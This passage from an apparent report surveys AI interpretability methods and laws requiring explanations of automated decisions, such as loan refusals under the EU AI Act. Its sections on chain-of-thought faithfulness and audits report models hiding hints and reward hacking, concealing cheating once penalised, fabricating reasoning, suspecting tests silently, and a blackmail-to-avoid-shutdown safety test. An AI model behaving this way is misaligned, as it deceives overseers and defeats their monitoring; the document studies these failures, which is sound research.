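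2. They run a prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the real model. They can't interpret these corrections. They also copy the attention patterns from the real model.
3. They calculate each feature's contribution to later features by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3.
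4. They remove the features and links that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They group features with similar meanings and test the result by suppressing the groups in the real model.

Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. That intermediate diagnosis could be much more useful to a doctor than a list of influential words.

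But the graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small model, leaving out tokens that were easy to predict. Without corrections, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. With corrections, it always produces the same output because the researchers have added whatever was missing, but it may still compute that output differently. Rudin made the same objection to post-hoc explanations of scoring models. The suppression tests partly answer it here because the researchers run them on the real model.

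### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated a sum near 92. The other calculated only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method, which children learn at school, does give 95, but the graph showed no sign of it. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding during training.

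A user would have had no reason to doubt the false account, though it wasn't a lie in any useful sense. The same could happen with a loan recommendation, because a model trained on thousands of refusal letters can write a typical reason for refusing someone, whatever produced the recommendation.

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases were chosen from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. At the same rate, about three in four loan recommendations would have no usable explanation.

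### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained both on about 4,000 requests and tested them on new ones, some of which used unfamiliar tricks to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful.

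The linear probe was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUC of 0.999. Classifiers that used one or a few autoencoder features did worse. Those with five or more features nearly matched it on familiar data but lost more accuracy than it did on the new data. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The autoencoder had also lost relevant information, since a probe that used its reconstruction instead of the original activations did 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the new data.

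The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It had seen other attempts fail too, and argued that good uses should be easier to find if the method were a big step forward. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even flawless features might not make a better classifier than a linear probe, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the features are real.

Marks has a point, because classification and explanation are different tasks. A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. In this experiment, the autoencoder's features revealed that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected this before the comparison. But for a lender that wants to flag suspicious applications, the linear probe is the better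 tool.

A later result, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), is harder to dismiss. The study tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features were known in advance. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

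### What remains unsolved

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of explaining a network into three steps, which are splitting it into parts, describing what each part does and checking the description. Each step has problems. Splitting a network into neurons, attention heads (the units of an attention layer) or whole layers works poorly, and there is no solid theory of why the features found by sparse autoencoders should be better. A description can cover what activates a part or what effect the part has, and researchers need both. To check their methods, they need more models with a known mechanism built in.

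Probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information about harmful intent in a model's activations even if the model never uses that information.

The March 2025 graphs also left the attention patterns unexplained, so they could show that information had moved from one word to another, but not why. In July 2025 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presented a method that adds this explanation. The Thread described the change as a major improvement but left many questions about attention open.

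Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) add practical objections in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Many studies explain only the next token, whereas people use models to write whole answers. Most methods also need the model's parameters and activations, so a lender that rents a model from another company can't use these methods. And when developers want to change how a model behaves, rewording its instructions or training it further often works better than methods based on interpretability.

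Labelling the graphs takes a lot of work as well. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to name and group the features. The labels were useful, but the paper covers only one model and a few tasks, and its method does not account for where in the text a feature occurs or how features influence each other.

Both leading teams have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work, but it now concentrates on catching and explaining bad behaviour in current models. Neither team has abandoned the older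 tools, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant of the sparse autoencoder in June.

### Turning activations into text

An important new method describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations, h, and writes a text about it. The second receives only that text and reconstructs the activations as ĥ. The researchers train both copies to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

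The first copy wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries of the text that the model had been reading. After the full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the first copy's texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the copies were apparently not using a secret code.

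The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

The texts also contain false statements at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. For a passage on Korean history, one text named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the passage, because nobody can directly check a claim about the model itself, such as that it was suspicious.

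Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested indirectly whether the texts its autoencoders produce about a model reflect something real. In one safety test, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't do so, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the texts called it a "constructed scenario". If the texts reflect something real, signs of suspicion should be more common in tests than in ordinary use. They appeared for 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic also tended to reduce the signs.

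Anthropic also had AI auditors investigate a model that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditors found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. At least 85% of the audits that used the method still failed. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for each set of activations. It is good for finding leads, but people may trust its output too much because it is fluent text from a language model. An investigator who reads that a model "suspected a test" needs to confirm it in another way.

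In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper that may help explain why models describe themselves so poorly. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's news feed *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that the paper compares this set, the "J-space", to one theory of conscious thought and uses it to develop a new tool, the "J-lens". If the finding holds for other models, even a model trained to be perfectly honest could describe only a small part of how it reached an answer.

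### Testing the reasoning that a model writes

Many models write a chain of thought, a text in which they reason before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it without special tools, so it would be convenient if it were faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Researchers test this by planting a hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used multiple-choice questions:

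1. They asked the model a question and noted its answer.
2. They asked again, with a hint that pointed to a different answer. For example, the question might mention that a Stanford professor favours option A.
3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

Some switches happen by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. Suppose that in a test with four options, 120 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the other two options, an average of 20 each. About 20 of the 120 switches were then probably due to chance and the other 100 to the hint. If 25 chains of thought mention the hint, the rate is 25%.

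That was in fact the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, reached 39%. Users would especially want to know about some of the hints, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned those 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the others, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

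In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks their output mentioned it less than 2% of the time. When a model was trained to solve harder problems, its output mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

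Attribution graphs can show what happens inside a model when its written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. They told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever answer they suggested.

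*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to automate this comparison. It builds small graphs for individual sentences of the reasoning and looks for mismatches between the graphs and the text. Because the graphs have weaknesses, a mismatch may be due to a fault in the graph.

The hint test detects only whether a model leaves out one particular influence, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. The hints were also so simple that a model could follow them without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models more complicated clues. When the models had to work through a clue to use it, they nearly always showed that work in their chain of thought.

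This is less reassuring for the models of late 2026, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. OpenAI has found that a reader is less able to detect problems from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The suspicions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. Signs of them appeared in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, but the model never mentioned them in its reasoning. These results measure different things from the hint test, so they can't show whether Chen and colleagues' rates have risen or fallen, but they suggest that the chain of thought now covers less of what happens in the model.

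### When a stated reason is useful anyway

A reason can support an answer even if it played no part in producing it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was a false description of how it did the addition, but anyone can follow it and confirm that 36 and 59 make 95. Similarly, a model may recommend refusing a loan and give as its reason that the payslips show €2,100 a month while the application says €2,600. The loan officer can compare the two documents, and if the figures differ, the application has a problem regardless of how the model reached its recommendation.

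Checking a model's stated reasons against the file can show whether its answer is right, but not whether it treated the applicant fairly. The income figures in a loan application may differ, as the model says, but the model may have recommended refusal because of the applicant's surname and would have overlooked the same difference in someone else's file. The sound justification then makes the discrimination harder to notice. The lender can test for this by changing only the surname and running both versions many times, since the model's answers vary. This test requires no access to the model's internal workings and doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself.

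A chain of thought is also useful for catching misconduct, because a model sometimes writes down what it is doing wrong. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to look for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the first model's actions and final answers. But when the researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers who want to keep this evidence therefore have to avoid training the chain of thought to look good.

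Another limit is that the model's reasoning can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. If the officer reads in it that the applicant's surname suggests a bad neighbourhood, the officer has found a serious fault and should stop relying on the recommendation. If only income and debt appear in the reasoning, the surname may still have affected the recommendation, as the hint affected the answer in most of the chains of thought that left it out.

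## Do current methods supply what the law asks for?

Legislators wrote the duties to explain AI without naming any method, so companies have to work out which method suits each duty. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues, who include a legal expert, tried to help by scoring ten post-hoc methods against three parts of the AI Act: Article 11 with Annex IV (technical documentation), Articles 13 and 14 (instructions and human oversight), and Article 86 (the right to an explanation).

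### How ten methods scored against the AI Act

The ten methods are those that at least ten of 30 recent surveys mention. Besides LIME and SHAP, they include:

- partial dependence plots (PDP), which show how the average score changes as one factor changes;
- Anchors, which looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the result;
- RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of rules that imitates the model;
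- CEM and DiCE, which search for small changes that would alter the result.

The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, in three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They also decided which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's score for a group is

Σ (weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ weights

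and its final score is the average over the groups that the provision requires. For SHAP and Article 86, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Property | Weight | SHAP's rating | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Names only factors that matter | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Overlooks no factor that matters | 1 | 5 | |
| Robustness | Similar cases get similar explanations | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
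| | Altered inputs can't easily distort it | 0.5 | 4 | |
| Complexity | Short | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.80. By the same formula, LIME gets 0.40.

Before scoring, the researchers exclude methods that give the wrong kind of explanation or give it at the wrong time. A provider writes the technical documentation before anyone has applied for a loan, so it needs an explanation of the model as a whole, which a method that only explains individual refusals can't give. Under Article 86, the applicant wants an explanation of one decision the lender has already made, which a plot of average scores doesn't provide.

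| Provision | Highest scores | Excluded methods |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 | PDP |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 | None |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 | LIME, Anchors, CEM, DiCE |

SHAP ranks first each time because it is the only method with the top rating for both faithfulness properties in the first table, and none of its ratings is below 3. It also passes every filter, since a lender can use it for one applicant or average its results over all applicants.

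The ratings are the weak point because they are expert opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one after reviewing the literature. The ranking held when the researchers made small changes to the legal weights, but that doesn't test the ratings. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness assume that its values are calculated exactly. If a lender's estimated values deserved only a 3 on both faithfulness properties, SHAP's score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. Even exact values can be misleading. In an example by Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP assigned zero importance to the only input that mattered.

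Averaging also hides problems. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers class as mandatory for that article. An applicant who asked twice could get two different reasons, and the method would still score well because its explanations are short. The robustness ratings cover altered inputs but not the possibility that a lender builds its model to deceive SHAP, which Slack and colleagues showed can be done.

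Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The score's relevance to compliance also depends on their reading of the law. If Article 86 requires only an account of the system's role, as some lawyers think, a lender can comply without any of these methods. The scores are best used to shortlist methods to test on the lender's own model.

### Filing a circuit as technical documentation

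None of this helps much with a language model, which has no fixed list of factors. Companies still use language models in high-risk systems, for example to read CVs and rank job applicants. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions that the provider of such a system should be able to answer.

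The provider is legally responsible for the whole recruitment system, but it often rents the model from another company, which has the answers to some of the questions. Punzi and colleagues expect the resulting gaps to make oversight harder for the employer, which would leave the job applicant worse off. An open model removes the secrecy, but the provider still can't tell how it ranks people just by inspecting it.

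A provider with full access to the model could look for a circuit, the small part of the network that is said to produce a given behaviour, and describe it in the technical documentation. The description would be useful to an authority only if another competent analyst, given the same model, would describe roughly the same circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and one simple task. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the bank, and Tom handed the form to" with the right name.

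An analyst looking for a circuit must choose, among other things, a search method, a way to switch off the rest of the network, a measure of success and a maximum circuit size. Mahale took every option from published software and ran all 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required standard. A fixed program turned each circuit from the other 7,561 combinations into a standardised statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

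These were the most common statements:

| Statement | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| Early layers, widely spread | 41.1% |
| Late layers, concentrated in few components | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderately spread | 8.7% |
| Six other statements together | 21.8% |

The two most common ones contradict each other. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses agree is roughly the sum of the squared shares:

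0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + … ≈ 0.27

The statements differ in 73.2% of pairs. Mahale suggests that a provider should file such a statement only if at least 80%, and preferably 90% or 95%, of the defensible analyses support it. Here, 41% of the analyses support the most common statement.

The analysts' explanations seem to differ in substance, not just in wording, because the circuits themselves hardly overlap. For the median pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. The circuits also succeeded on different examples, with barely more agreement than chance would produce.

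Another objection is that a large circuit will look more widely spread than a small one, whatever the model is doing. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, and also tried fixing one of the analyst's choices:

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| All analysts measure success in the same way | 59.4% |
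| Size removed from the statement and held equal | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, with size removed and held equal | 38.2% |

The circuits do better than random ones, so they contain some information about the model. But 27.1% disagreement is a lot for a statement as crude as "early", "middle" or "late", and that figure makes the method look better than it is because it includes the two largest sizes, with 5,000 and 10,000 connections, which never produced disagreement. At each of the smaller sizes, statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs, and small circuits are the ones that somebody could hope to understand.

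The study covers one small model and one task, so it doesn't show what would happen with the far larger models that companies use. Mahale has planned a repeat on a second model, but that one is about as small. Discarding some of the analyses also skewed the results, because one of the four ways of measuring success accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of a quarter.

If a standards body prescribed every choice, all analysts would file the same statement, but it might be wrong, just as some saliency maps stay the same however much the network changes. Mahale proposes that providers instead report the share of defensible analyses that supports their statement. This seems better, because an authority can see how fragile a finding is without deciding which analysis was right.

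Despite this result, providers can comply with Annex IV, which requires a description of the system's "general logic" and doesn't mention circuits. A provider can describe how it designed, trained and tested the system. But an authority probably won't learn from the file why a language model prefers some job applicants to others.

### Why a complete explanation can't always be short

Better methods might produce more stable circuits and more accurate attributions, but they would still face a limit. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved in May that the following can't all be true at once:

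- The task is complex.
- The AI system does it well.
- The explanation is completely faithful.
- The explanation is short enough for people to understand.

"Completely faithful" here means that a computer can work out from the explanation exactly how likely the system is to give each possible output. Suzuki and Wang rely only on the fact that nobody can take in an extremely long explanation, so they don't define what makes one understandable.

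Their inequality is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is an input, Y is the right output and Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system gives to that output. The first term is therefore small if the system performs well. The length of the explanation in characters is |e|, and each character takes up to L bits to store. C(Y|X) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. E stands for the average over all cases, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI system. Leaving out the small terms, this means:

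average error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The reason comes from data compression. If you know from an explanation exactly which outputs a system gives high probability, you can store the right output in a short code, and the better the system is, the shorter the code. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the right output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

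Suppose the shortest program for the right image takes 1,000,000 bits on average, and an image generator's average error is 400,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of one image must then contain about 600,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is roughly 86,000 characters, or more than 30 pages.

The theorem places almost no limit on how short an explanation of a credit score can be. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, because the program can contain it. A score between 0 and 1,000 takes ten bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short and completely faithful explanation of the lender's model, such as a scorecard. A lender therefore can't use the theorem to justify a vague refusal letter. Even for a chatbot, the minimum length that follows from the theorem can't be much greater than the length of the chatbot's answer.

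### Does any law require complete faithfulness?

Suzuki and Wang conclude that lawmakers should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The main laws on refused loans already make this assumption. The CJEU asks for a concise account and said a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation. American lenders only have to give the principal reasons. Sovrano and colleagues also read Article 86 as not requiring a complete explanation. They think the technical documentation should be complete, but its readers are authorities, and it can be hundreds of pages long.

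EU and American law do require that whatever part of the explanation a lender chooses to give is true. "Without the missed payments, you would have scored 650" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but rerunning the model without them can confirm it. The theorem doesn't rule out such statements, because it applies only to complete explanations.

So the methods meet some duties much better than others:

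| Duty | What the explanation has to do | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automatic refusal | Describe truthfully and concisely how the data led to the result | A scorecard, or a counterfactual that someone has checked by rerunning the model |
| US credit notice | Name the principal reasons accurately | A scorecard's points; for a deep network, attributions that depend on the baseline |
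| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Help staff to interpret the output and notice mistakes | Test results and warnings about unusual cases, more than attributions |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Describe the system's general logic to authorities | A description of the design and tests; for a language model, no reliable account of its inner workings |

The US credit notice is the hardest requirement to meet with a deep network. A counterfactual is either true or false of the model, but the notice must give the "principal" reasons for a decision. That implies a ranking, and defensible methods can rank the same factors differently.

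### What lawmakers could require instead

Rudin would require interpretable models for important decisions wherever they are accurate enough. This would solve most of the problems in the table for a lender, who could use the same scorecard to prepare the letter to the applicant, the guidance for loan officers and the file for the authorities. Sovrano and colleagues left out models that are interpretable to begin with, so their scoring isn't evidence against this idea. SHAP came first among ways of explaining an opaque model, but that doesn't show that using an opaque model is a good idea.

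Deciding what "accurate enough" means is difficult. A lender that would lose money by using a slightly less accurate model will argue that its deep network is necessary, and a regulator would need the lender's data to check that claim.

Suzuki and Wang would accept partial explanations and concentrate on the parts that matter for the use in question. This is realistic, but at present the company usually chooses those parts. To keep companies from picking whatever is hardest to contest, a regulator could make lenders, for example, commit to a method and a baseline in advance, or let applicants name a factor and find out what would have happened without it.

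Others would rely on testing and records, which was also the European expert group's fallback for opaque models. Comparing decisions across groups is the most reliable way to find discrimination, and it also works for a rented language model. But it doesn't give refused applicants an explanation they can contest. A model can also pass a fairness test and still refuse one person because of someone else's missed payments.

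The case for interpretable models in credit scoring is strong enough that lenders should have to justify using anything else, and the evidence on tabular data suggests that they often could not. There are no interpretable language models to require yet, so it would be more honest to require tests, logs and checkable statements than an account of the model's reasoning that nobody can verify. Anyone who wants a full explanation of an important decision therefore has a good argument for not using a language model to make it.

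### Interpretability in release assessments and audits

Testing is also limited, because it can find only the problems testers think to look for. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, without looking inside the model. They want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, such as whether to release a model, and think most work in the field doesn't support such decisions.

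Their examples of work that does include Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activations during a safety audit in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's text descriptions of activations also suggested that, during some tests, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not write this down.

The later finding matters for any decision that relies on tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Interpretability is useful as a check on the other evidence, but it can't rule out a hidden motive. Anthropic's AI auditors usually missed one even when they had these descriptions.

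None of this gives a user or a refused applicant an explanation. The developer also does the work itself, with access to the model that outsiders usually lack, though outside audits could change that. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the companies promised to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safety controls work.

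The deadlines came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

| By the end of | What the company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Created its own safety-monitoring team, appointed an outside auditor, and published a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for these controls and, if possible, had independent board members check that it is keeping to them |

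The auditors have no deadline, and none of these commitments mentions interpretability or access to a model's internal workings. An auditor can check many controls without either, for example by testing whether a filter blocks dangerous requests. It is harder to see how an auditor without them could judge whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might let its auditor examine a model's activations while the other provides only written policies and test reports.
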